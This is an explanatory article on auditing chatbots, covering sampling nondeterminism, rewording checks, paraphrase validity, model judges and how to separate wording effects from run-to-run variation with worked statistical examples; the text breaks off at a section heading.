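# Robustness of language model evaluations to rewording of questions and the limits of small-sample audits

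## How a chatbot audit works and why wording matters

A chatbot audit is a test in which outsiders or the developer put chosen questions to a deployed language model and report on the answers. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next, and a chatbot is a product built around one. Chatbots have repeatedly failed in public. New York City's chatbot, for instance, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their employees' tips (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025, *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*).

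Most outside auditors never see inside the system. They send it questions and draw conclusions from patterns in the answers, which researchers call black-box auditing. Following earlier work, Harvey and colleagues distinguish between audits of the organisation that built a model, audits of the model alone, and audits of an application, meaning the finished product with its instructions, search tools and filters. Evidence about a model may not hold for the products that run on it.

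A chatbot may answer a question differently when the question is reworded, or even when it is repeated word for word. A black-box auditor who asks each question once, in one phrasing, cannot detect either kind of change.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred draws, and each one changes the input to all the later ones.

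Temperature is the setting that controls how much the draw favours likely tokens. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose that at temperature 1 three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At temperature 0.5 the same scores give about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches 0, the leading token's probability approaches 100%, so at a setting of 0 software picks the highest-scoring token every time. In theory, the same prompt then always produces the same output, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

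Language models often give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, the setting at which they always pick the highest-scoring token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digits can change which one the model picks. After the company's engineers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts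 were identical.

Auditors of commercial models cannot make that repair, and some cannot lower the temperature either. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets a non-default temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not offer the setting either, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task three times to see how much the results varied. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, even though the number of valid test cases differed between runs for 10 of the 43 software requirements in the task.

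Users also can't see all of the input. Providers commonly place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's message, and it may contain the current date. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models, changing only that date, with dates throughout 2024. On multiple-choice tests unrelated to the date, accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points, and on school-level mathematics by up to 14. Two ordinary days would usually differ by much less, since these are the extremes of a year. No date was reliably good or bad. OpenAI's server adds the date for GPT-5.1 even if the user leaves the system prompt empty. Two runs of that model on the same day always gave identical scores, while scores across one week varied by up to 4 points.

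The date experiment also shows why wording matters. When the identical question is asked again in a fresh conversation, the model draws its answer from roughly the same probabilities. This is a repeat, and the differences between repeats are run-to-run variation. Changing the text, even by an irrelevant date, changes the model's input and therefore the probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues wrote the system prompt in six ways for one small model, its accuracy varied about as much as it had across the dates.

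### The steps of an audit

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a large audit from Stanford University, illustrates the usual sequence, which starts with deciding what to test. The audit tested how accurately commercial chatbots answer factual questions about the day's news in six languages.

To create the questions, they collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services (US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 questions from each service's articles, in that service's language, with five answer options per question. The questions asked for details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation, and the wrong answers were plausible and close to the correct one. This produced 2,100 questions over the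 14 days.

The Stanford team tested six models: Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 4. An auditor can type questions into the chat interface, the website or app that ordinary users see, or write software that queries the model through an API, a programming interface. The team used the API, which is much faster for thousands of questions, and switched on each provider's own web search. But the API and the chat interface can deliver different systems. Of the products in the audit, only Grok and Claude had published system prompts that the team could quote. Grok's prompt describes the model's knowledge as continuously updated, whereas Claude's gives a cutoff date and instructs the model to admit that it may not know of later events. Suzgun and colleagues leave open how much such instructions contribute to the differences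 between products.

The team put each day's questions to all six models in parallel, so that the web would be in a similar state when each model searched it. Each model answered each question once, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. If a reply was malformed, the team retried the question up to three times. This produced 12,600 responses.

Labelling turns those responses into data. Here a program compared the chosen letter with the answer key. This is about as simple as labelling gets, but it still produced odd cases. Asked which department houses India's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 correctly identified the Cabinet Secretariat, option D, in its explanation but gave A as its final answer, so the program marked it wrong. Grok 4 calculated an average audience of 4.95 million for the television series *Dawson's Creek* and chose "five million", which was also marked wrong because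 the BBC article had "about six million". Labelling answers in free prose requires far more judgement.

*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the authors' summary for general readers, reports an average accuracy of 88.1% across six models. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and GPT-4o mini (69.0%). Every model did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79.3%, against 89–91% for the other services. Even without GPT-4o mini, about 16% of Hindi answers were wrong, compared with 5–8% in the others.

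The last step is to generalise from these questions, models and days, which is where auditors can most easily claim too much. These results may not generalise because the BBC is unusually easy to find on the web, all queries came from servers in the United States, and providers update their models constantly. On a later day, the team asked the same questions with and without the answer options, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% without them. Dropping the options makes the task harder, so this was not strictly a rewording. But it does show that one decision about how to ask can change a headline figure by 16 points without changing the ranking of the models.

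Suzgun and colleagues also worry that their phrasing may have favored Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote all the questions and came first, because a model may do better on questions written in its own style. They therefore advise against reading much into gaps of under one point at the top of the table. The Hindi gap is much harder to attribute to one model's style because it is nearly ten points and appears in all six models.

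### Questions, wordings, repeats and models

An auditor who wants more evidence can add questions, phrase each question in more than one way, ask the identical question again, or test more models. If every question goes to every model in every wording the same number of times, then

answers to collect = questions × wordings × repeats × models.

The Stanford audit's size came almost entirely from its number of questions: 2,100 × 1 × 1 × 6 = 12,600. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) describes the opposite approach, with 200 calls to each model. Each call was a single message in a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. All the calls ran within a few minutes on one morning and used the providers' default sampling settings, whose values the providers do not disclose. At the small end, the British think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools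 for *Revealed* (2026), giving 400 answers per round.

The four numbers are multiplied together, so a modest increase in any one of them can add many answers to the total. The table applies the formula to the Stanford design. Only its first row describes answers that were actually collected.

| Design | Questions | Wordings | Repeats | Models | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by Suzgun and colleagues | 2,100 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12,600 |
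| With three extra wordings of every question | 2,100 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 50,400 |
| With four wordings, each asked five times | 2,100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 252,000 |
| Four wordings and five repeats, for a tenth of the questions | 210 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 25,200 |

Even the version that covers only a tenth of the questions needs twice as many answers as the original audit. Questions about same-day news also have to be repeated quickly, because the search results may be different a week later. Auditors with limited budgets therefore tend to reword only some of their questions.

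### The rewording check

A rewording check means asking some or all of the audit questions again in other words and comparing the answers, or the findings drawn from them. It usually runs like this:

1. Choose the questions to reword, either all of them or a random sample.
2. Write one or more new versions of each, by hand or with a language model, and have a person confirm that the meaning is the same.
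3. Put the old and new versions to the same model, each in a fresh conversation, with the same settings and close together in time.
4. Label all the answers by the rules of the main audit. If the answers are long prose, software can also score how similar two answers are in meaning and how positive or negative each one sounds.
5. Compare the answers pair by pair, then recompute the audit's main finding from the reworded questions and set it beside the original.

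One of the Stanford questions concerned an aborted rehearsal for NASA's Artemis II launch: "What specifically caused the early termination of that first rehearsal?" A reworded version might be "Why did NASA cut that first rehearsal short?" The correct answer, a hydrogen leak, and the other four options stay the same. The Stanford team also ran a test that altered a fact in each question, for example by crediting a statistic to the wrong organisation. Accuracy among the four models tested fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. This drop reflects how the models handle false premises rather than their sensitivity to wording, because changing a fact changes the question being asked.

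Step 2 is easy to get wrong even when nobody means to change the meaning. Harvey and colleagues examined a collection of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard American English for an earlier study. The workers also made many of the tweets more formal, and in over 10% of the pairs the original contained more swear words than the rewrite. A model that responds differently to the two versions may be responding to the swearing rather than the dialect. For their own audit of Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus, Harvey and colleagues generated new requests in several dialects. They found that Rufus gave lower-quality responses to prompts in minoritised dialects, especially when the prompts contained typing errors. Some real users therefore get worse service because they don't phrase requests the way an auditor would.

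After rewording the questions, an auditor needs to determine whether the finding depends on the wording and whether there are enough answers to tell. A large gap between languages may remain even when individual answers change, but a few changed answers may reverse the order of two closely ranked models. With only one answer per wording, a changed answer could come from the new words or from randomness in the model's answers. If nothing changes across thirty reworded questions, the finding may be robust, or the sample may have been too small to include the questions on which wording matters.

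## When a reworded question is still the same question

A changed answer shows a wording effect only if the two wordings ask the same question, and "the same" can mean several things. For example, a rewording of "Should the city ban cars from the centre?" may be the same question in one sense but not in another.

The most basic standard is that the two versions have the same truth conditions, so that whatever the facts are, a correct answer to one is a correct answer to the other. (If one version contains a negation, yes to one has to mean no to the other.) A stricter standard is that they have the same range of sensible answers. Adding "yes or no?" to "Should the city ban cars from the centre?" meets the first standard but fails the second, because "it depends on the bus service" is a sensible reply to the original and a poor reply to the new version. The third standard is that an ordinary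 user would take the two versions for the same request. "Should the city finally ban cars from the centre?" allows all the replies that the original does but fails this standard, because "finally" suggests that the asker wants the ban.

Two questions can also have different literal answers and still be heard as the same request. Most people would hear the same request in "Is there a pharmacy nearby?" and "Where is the nearest pharmacy?", although the literal answer to the first is yes or no and the answer to the second is a location.

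The standard for treating a reworded question as the same question depends on the finding the auditor wants to check. For an audit of factual accuracy, such as the Stanford news audit, it is usually enough that both wordings have the same truth conditions and answer key. Audits of advice or opinions need a stricter standard, because a good adviser may respond to what the wording reveals about the asker.

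### Four difficult pairs

| Pair | Same truth conditions? | Same sensible answers? | Same request to an ordinary user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" and "not allow" | Yes | Yes | Often not, because "forbid" sounds harsher |
| Active and passive | Nearly always | Nearly always | Usually, unless the passive is clumsy or omits who acted |
| Neutral and slanted | Often not, because slant tends to bring in assumptions | No | No |
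| Existing policy and new policy | No, although the trade-off is the same | Only partly | No |

Survey researchers met this problem long before chatbots. In 1941 Donald Rugg compared two versions of a question about free speech. When interviewers asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% of respondents said it should not. When they asked a similar sample whether it should forbid such speeches, only 46% said it should. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s and found a gap in the same direction. The usual explanation is that people who mildly object to the speeches are reluctant to endorse a word as strong as "forbid". A chatbot that reverses its position between the two questions shows a wording effect by the standard of truth conditions, but people show the same effect.

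Changing "forbid" to "allow" also reverses what "yes" and "no" mean. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models leaned towards "no" on moral questions, even when a logically equivalent rewording called for "yes". That tendency could make a model's position change between the "forbid" and "allow" versions, with little influence from the verb itself. To test the verb alone, an auditor can replace the "yes" and "no" answer options with full statements, such as "these speeches should be legal".

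Turning an active sentence into a passive one usually preserves its meaning. "Pat loves Chris" and "Chris is loved by Pat" describe the same fact, and *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to illustrate one of five types of rewording. But "Everyone in the room speaks two languages" leaves open which languages each person speaks, while "Two languages are spoken by everyone in the room" suggests that they all speak the same two. Long passages pose a more practical problem. When Chataigner and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o change the voice of short stories about two people, it often left out substantial parts of the longer ones.

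### Slant as a deliberate variable

A slanted question usually contains a claim as well as a request. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, five per topic: one neutral, two mildly slanted (liberal and conservative) and two emotionally charged. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The mildly conservative one asks for the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico, and the charged liberal one asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die.

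These are five different questions. A list of costs would be a sensible answer to the question about costs but a lopsided answer to the neutral one. Using all five in a rewording check would produce many changed answers, but those changes would not show whether the model is sensitive to wording alone.

OpenAI instead tested whether ChatGPT remains objective when users push it. A language model graded each answer separately, rather than checking whether answers matched, for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as ChatGPT's own or covering only one side. By OpenAI's standard, tone may follow the user's, but reasoning, coverage and factual grounding should not vary with the question's slant. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones, with charged liberal questions having the largest effect. To test how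 models handle provocation in this way, an auditor needs questions that differ in meaning.

Slant is a problem in a rewording check when the rewriter adds it by accident. For example, a rewriter may change "What are the effects of a higher minimum wage?" to "What damage does a higher minimum wage do?" Any change in the answer would then be a reasonable response to a different question.

### Existing and new policies

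The largest recent effect of this kind appears in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a 2026 paper in *Environmental Research Communications* by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. Status quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. In one pair of prompts, the user is a political staffer considering a rule that would stop wind turbines while birds migrate, giving up 1% of the emissions they save. The chatbot advises against introducing the rule, but if the rule already exists and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

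ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how Wynes and colleagues wrote 24 base scenarios by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings. They ran each scenario with trade-offs of every whole percentage from 1 to 100, presenting the policy once as new and once as existing. This gave 24 × 100 × 2 = 4,800 prompts per model and 28,800 answers from six chatbots. Another model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

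The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reported this as "7.5 times more likely", but 7.5 is a ratio of odds, and the rate only about doubled. The odds of going ahead were 70 to 30 for existing plans and 34 to 66 for new ones, a ratio of about 4.5. The published figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares similar scenarios. The preference for existing policies appeared whether they helped or harmed the climate, and differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation.

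The trade-off was identical in both versions, which supports calling the result a wording effect. But introducing a policy and repealing it are different acts. A repeal has its own drawbacks, and an existing policy has a track record that a proposal lacks. Wynes, in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), accepts that favouring the status quo may be good in other contexts, such as proven medical advice. The yes/no format also matters. In the pair that Anthropocene Magazine quotes, one version asks whether to implement a policy and the other whether to repeal it. "No" preserves the current arrangement both times, so that pair cannot distinguish a habit of answering "no" from a preference for the status quo.

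People also respond to whether an option is described as planned or already in place. In the experiment behind *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), researchers showed a large, nationally representative sample a description of a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Some participants were told the layout was planned and others that it already existed. The layout was otherwise identical, but those told it was planned rated it lower. Pilli and Nallur (2026) also found status quo bias when 1,648 people completed classic decision tasks in conversation with a chatbot.

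Whether or not this reaction is justified, it shows that ordinary users hear two different requests, so an auditor should not count "existing" and "new" as two wordings of one question. The contrast should be tested and reported separately, as in the Waterloo study. Auditors also have to watch for it in ordinary rewrites. Rewording "Should the council introduce a parking charge?" as "Is the council's parking charge a good idea?" turns a proposal into an existing policy, and that change alone may be enough to reverse a chatbot's advice.

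### How auditors produce rewordings

Writing new versions by hand gives an auditor the most control over meaning, but it is slow, and people change tone without noticing, as the crowdworkers who rewrote tweets did.

A more systematic method is to apply one fixed operation at a time, such as replacing verbs and adjectives with synonyms or turning active sentences into passive ones. Linguists have catalogued these operations, and Chataigner and colleagues draw on a list of 25. If answers change after a synonym swap, the auditor knows what kind of edit caused the change. However, an operation that preserves the meaning of one sentence can change the meaning of another. In Chataigner and colleagues' collection, replacing a preposition turned "the family with young kids" into "the family for young kids".

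Language models can also rewrite questions freely on a large scale. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned each survey question in their training set into 25 variants. They used the variants, but never the original questions, to train three base models on the opinions of different groups. The models still expressed the intended opinions when answering the originals, and did so more strongly than on questions with no variants in the training data. The variants must therefore have kept much of the original meaning. But training can still work with a few bad variants among 25, whereas a rewording check with one new version per question may count each bad one as a flip.

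The rewriter of a multiple-choice question has to see the answer options. Suppose a survey asks how big a problem crime is, with options from "very big" to "not a problem". A rewriter that sees only the question may produce "Is crime rising or falling?", which none of the options answers. A model forced to choose one will give an answer with no clear meaning, but a program that compares option letters will still record it as a valid answer.

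Finally, an auditor can imitate the people who use the system. Chataigner and colleagues argue that free paraphrasing produces phrasings that no real user would type and misses the phrasings of some groups altogether. They illustrate this gap in a diagram but do not quantify it. To address it, they choose a group of users before any rewriting, identify the features of that group's language, and turn those features into instructions. For African American English, the instructions covered features such as leaving out "are" ("They walking too fast") and using "be" for habitual actions.

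This is still a model's imitation of a dialect, and a list of grammatical features leaves out much of what users do, such as making typos. Real users' messages would be better evidence of how people write, but few outside auditors have them, and two users rarely ask exactly the same thing.

### How often rewrites fail

Chataigner and colleagues reworded items from BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when they answer questions about short scenes. Each item has a context (the scene), a question and answer options, and the researchers reworded only the context. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 produced up to five rewrites of each type for 120 contexts about gender identity. Human annotators accepted a rewrite only if it made the requested kind of change, kept the meaning and sounded like something a person would write.

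| Type of rewrite | GPT-4o: rewrites accepted | DeepSeek-V3: rewrites accepted | GPT-4o: contexts with at least one accepted | DeepSeek-V3: contexts with at least one accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 84.9% | 65.2% | 85.7% | 82.5% |
| Synonyms | 84.3% | 71.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Active or passive voice | 76.3% | 74.4% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Formal style | 91.9% | 88.7% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
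| African American English | 63.6% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 95.8% |

Between 8% and 36% of the rewrites failed, depending on the type and the model. Many of the failed rewrites kept the meaning, such as a dialect rewrite that hardly changed anything. Synonym rewrites were the most likely to change the meaning. About 45% of the failed ones did so, which is roughly 7% of all GPT-4o's synonym rewrites and 13% of DeepSeek's. One of them changed two people "interviewing an engineering candidate" to "discussing with an engineering hopeful".

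An automatic filter had let that example through. The filters combined thresholds for similarity of meaning with a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model. They worked less well for synonyms and formal style than for the other types of rewording. Chataigner and colleagues conclude that no single threshold is enough and that auditors still need some human annotation.

### Two models as judges

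Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, used language models for most of the vetting. Their test, ProtectionBench, has 285 questions in which a person or animal is in little danger while an object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model has to say which it would deal with first. Four human raters always chose the object. All nine models in the study sometimes chose the person or animal.

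Li and colleagues made the 285 questions by substituting different animals and people into 34 scenarios, so the questions are not rewordings of one another. But each scenario is a template that many questions share, and a quirk in its wording could affect them all. To test whether the result depended on the phrasing, they had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reword every question once. They told it to keep the physical facts, the numbers, the waiting time and the order of the two options, and not to add hazards or moral rules.

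Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then compared each rewrite with its original, without seeing each other's verdicts. They judged, as separate criteria, whether the rewrite had the same meaning, kept the constraints of the task, was natural English and changed the wording substantially. The last criterion matters because an auditor learns very little from a near-copy, even though it passes any test of meaning. A rejection by either model on any criterion removed the rewrite. This left 262 of the 285 rewrites, covering all 34 scenarios.

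The researchers read 50 rewrites themselves and found no change of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, up to about 6% of the accepted rewrites, or 15 questions, could still have changed the meaning. The accepted example that they print in full is debatable. The original mentions a dog in the rain before a watercolour painting on a bench, and asks which the model would "deal with" first. The rewrite mentions the painting first and asks which the model would "attend to". The physical facts are the same, but "attend to" arguably suits a dog better than a painting.

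Another weakness is that GLM 5.3 Flash was also one of the nine models under test. A model may be more likely to answer two texts alike if it regards them as equivalent, so its verdicts could have favoured rewrites on which its answers were stable. Neither judge saw the tested models' answers, so neither could select rewrites directly on that basis. It would still be safer to keep tested models out of the vetting, as Chataigner and colleagues kept theirs out of the rewriting.

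Each model then answered every accepted rewrite four times. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the person or animal in 14.7% of its answers to the original questions and 11.7% of its answers to the rewrites. The rate went from 16.7% to 15.7% for Kimi K3, from 17.4% to 19.5% for GLM 5.3 Flash, and from 78.6% to 73.0% for Jev 1.13, a model built for structured decisions. Jev still chose the person or animal far more often than the other three models after the rewording.

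Smaller effects remain possible. For GLM, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −4.8 to +9.1 percentage points. The comparison also included differences other than wording. Li and colleagues reused the old answers to the original questions instead of collecting new ones alongside the rewrites, and GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the new free-text answers, whereas other models had done most of the earlier labelling.

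Elsewhere in the study, Li and colleagues used paraphrase as a control for a change of meaning. Before choosing, some models had correctly stated that the object was at greater risk. The researchers edited that statement and let the model continue. For one model, dots3-note-prev, removing the information about risk reduced object-first choices from 97.1% to 81.5%. A paraphrase that kept the information reduced them to 91.4%, so more than a third of the drop appeared when only the wording changed. The same method would suit a study of existing and new policies. By also rewording each version without changing its meaning, the auditor could compare the effect of the policy's status with the effect of wording alone.

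### What happens to rejected rewrites

An auditor has to reject rewrites that change the question, but doing so also removes questions from the audit, probably not at random. Judges are most likely to object to a rewrite when the question's meaning depends on its exact words, and those are the questions on which a model's answers are most likely to change.

The 23 questions missing from the ProtectionBench check could change its result considerably. Suppose a model's usual answer had changed on 26 of the 262 accepted questions, or 10%. With sound rewordings of the missing questions, the figure for the full set could be anywhere from 9% (26 of 285), if the answer changed on none of them, to 17% (49 of 285), if it changed on all of them. An auditor who reports only the 10% leaves out this range.

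Chataigner and colleagues handled failures differently. When no rewrite of a context passed the filters, they put the original back, so that every version of the test had the same number of items. An unchanged context cannot produce a wording effect, which dilutes the result:

measured change = share of items actually reworded × change among those items.

Annotators accepted at least one of GPT-4o's dialect rewrites for only 63% of contexts, and the data set used the original wording for the rest. If answers changed on 10% of the contexts with a valid rewrite, the change across the whole data set would be 6.3%. Chataigner and colleagues still found that rewording lowered accuracy or made it more variable for almost all of the nine models they tested, so including the originals did not hide the effect, though it may have made it look smaller.

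Filters for natural language can also exclude valid rewrites. The predictability measure rejected a disproportionate number of valid rewrites in African American English, presumably because the model behind it had been trained on less of the dialect, so Chataigner and colleagues removed its threshold for dialect rewrites. Keeping it would have left rewrites closer to standard English, and the tested models might have looked steadier than they are for people who speak the dialect.

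When a rewrite fails, the simplest remedy is to request another until one passes, without looking at the tested models' answers in the meantime. If none passes, the auditor can leave the question out and report how many were omitted and why. The auditor can also run the rejected rewrites with little extra effort and report those results separately. If answers change mainly on the rejected rewrites, a person can compare each one with its original and decide whether the question changed or only its wording.

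## Telling a wording effect from run-to-run variation

A chatbot that answers "yes" to a question and "no" to a careful rewording might also have answered "no" to the original if asked again. To attribute the change to the rewording, an auditor needs a noise baseline, which is how much two answers to the identical wording differ.

Researchers who have people sort texts into categories check separately whether one person labels a text the same way twice and whether different people label it the same way. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) applied this distinction to language models in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*. They measured consistency across repeats of one prompt, and then across several rewordings of it.

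### How often identical questions get different answers

If a model answers "yes" to a yes/no question with probability p, two independent answers to the same wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 90%, that is 18%. If an auditor rewords a set of such questions once and 18% of the answers change, run-to-run variation alone is enough to explain the result.

A real wording effect adds little to this figure. Suppose the model says "yes" 60% of the time to one wording and 80% of the time to another. Two answers to the first wording differ 48% of the time and two answers to the second 32% of the time, which averages 40%. An answer to the first and an answer to the second differ 44% of the time. In general, if p₁ and p₂ are the "yes" rates for the two wordings,

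disagreement between wordings − average disagreement within wordings = (p₁ − p₂)².

If rewording a question changes the share of "yes" answers by 20 percentage points, it adds only 4 points to the disagreement already expected from run-to-run variation. Counting changed answers is therefore a poor way to detect a wording effect. Auditors can detect it better by asking each wording several times and comparing the shares of "yes".

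*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) measured baseline run-to-run variation. The researchers took 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journal articles and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false, repeating the identical prompt ten times for each. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

| Answers to a hypothesis | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
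|---|---|---|
| All ten right | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All ten wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Cicek and colleagues stress that the model gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses in 2025. That figure combines error with inconsistency, because it includes the 13.9% of hypotheses that the model got wrong every time. The model's answers were inconsistent on only 13.2%. In several cases it answered "true" five times and "false" five times, according to Cicek in *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* (The Brighter Side of News).

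These results also indicate how often answers would differ by chance in a rewording check with one answer per wording. Ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 9 disagree if the answers split nine to one and 25 disagree if they split five to five. Two answers from GPT-5 mini to the identical prompt would therefore disagree on between 3% and 7% of all 719 hypotheses. If an auditor reworded every hypothesis once and 5% of the answers changed, run-to-run variation alone could explain the change.

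Cicek and colleagues never changed the wording, so their study cannot show how much wording matters. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes the extreme case, a model whose score never changes when the same prompt is repeated but does change when the prompt is reworded. A test that only repeated the same prompt would give that model a perfect consistency of 1.000. Consistency also does not imply accuracy. GPT-5 mini recognised only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had failed to support, because it tended to call every hypothesis true.

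### A worked example

An auditor puts one yes/no question to a chatbot in five wordings, ten times each. The chatbot answers "yes" 60%, 70%, 50%, 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. The 30-point gap between the third and fourth wordings looks like a clear wording effect.

To check, the auditor first measures how far apart the five shares are. The usual measure is the variance, found by adding up the squared distances from the mean and dividing by the number of shares minus one. The mean is 64%, so the variance is

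(0.04² + 0.06² + 0.14² + 0.16² + 0.04²) / 4 = 0.013.

The next step is to work out how much variance chance would produce if the wording made no difference. A share based on n answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n from one batch to the next. For the five wordings, p(1 − p) is 0.24, 0.21, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.24, which averages 0.22. With ten repeats, chance alone would give a variance of about 0.022.

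The five shares are closer together than chance would usually put them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that noisy estimates vary more than the true values behind them, and that the excess equals the average variance of the noise. Subtracting this average from the observed variance gives an estimate of the true variance. Here 0.013 − 0.022 is negative, which a variance cannot be, so the estimate is zero and the data show no wording effect.

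If the auditor had asked the question 100 times in each wording and obtained the same five shares, the variance due to chance would drop to about 0.0022, leaving 0.0108 due to wording. The standard deviation due to wording, a typical distance from the mean, is the square root of 0.0108, or about 10 percentage points.

| | 10 repeats per wording | 100 repeats per wording |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the five shares | 0.013 | 0.013 |
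| Variance expected from chance | 0.022 | 0.0022 |
| Estimated variance due to wording | 0 | 0.0108 |
| Standard deviation of the wording effect | None shown | About 10 points |
| Probability of at least this much spread if wording made no difference | About 69% | About 0.02% |

The last row comes from a chi-square test, a standard test of whether several shares differ by more than chance.

The result with ten repeats does not rule out a wording effect. If the true effect had a standard deviation of 10 points, an auditor using ten repeats would still see a spread this small or smaller about one time in five.

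Even with 100 repeats, the estimate of 10 points is rough because it rests on five wordings. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 5 points to more than 30. More repeats would barely narrow that interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from which five wordings the auditor happened to write. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports the same difficulty with a design that used three phrasings.

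### The components of variation

Most audits ask many questions, sometimes over several days, so there are more sources of variation to separate. If the sources act independently, their variances add up:

total variance = question + wording + date or version + repeat.

| Component | What changes | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing the auditor controls | Measure the variance among answers to the same question in the same wording on the same day |
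| Wording | The words, but not the meaning | Measure the variance among the averages for different wordings of a question, then subtract the part due to repeats |
| Question | The subject of the question | Measure the variance among the averages for different questions, then subtract the parts due to wording and repeats |
| Date or version | The day, and possibly the system behind the chatbot | Ask the same questions in the same wordings on several days, then subtract the same-day variation |

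In practice, software estimates all the components together by fitting a mixed model, which has a separate random term for each source of variation. The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners want to know how much of a mark reflects the pupil and how much reflects the choice of questions or the marker. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, uses such models to break down the variance in AI test results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends starting with a small pilot that runs every question in every wording on every model.

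The pilot needs to repeat each combination of question and wording, because an auditor with only one answer for each cannot tell whether an odd answer reflects how that wording affects that question or just chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers tests that language models grade, says that one run is not enough to compute a design's noise level, and uses three runs for that reason.

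An auditor who puts 200 topics into the same four templates can estimate the overall effect of each template, because one template may raise the share of "yes" answers on every topic. If the auditor instead rewords each question individually, the second version of one question has nothing in common with the second version of another, so there is no overall effect to estimate, only variation among the wordings of each question.

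Effects on individual questions can also cancel out in the average. Suppose rewording raises the share of "yes" from 60% to 80% on one question and lowers it from 80% to 60% on another. The average is 70% both times. This rewording would affect an audit that quotes the chatbot's position on each question, but not one that reports only the average.

### How large each component is

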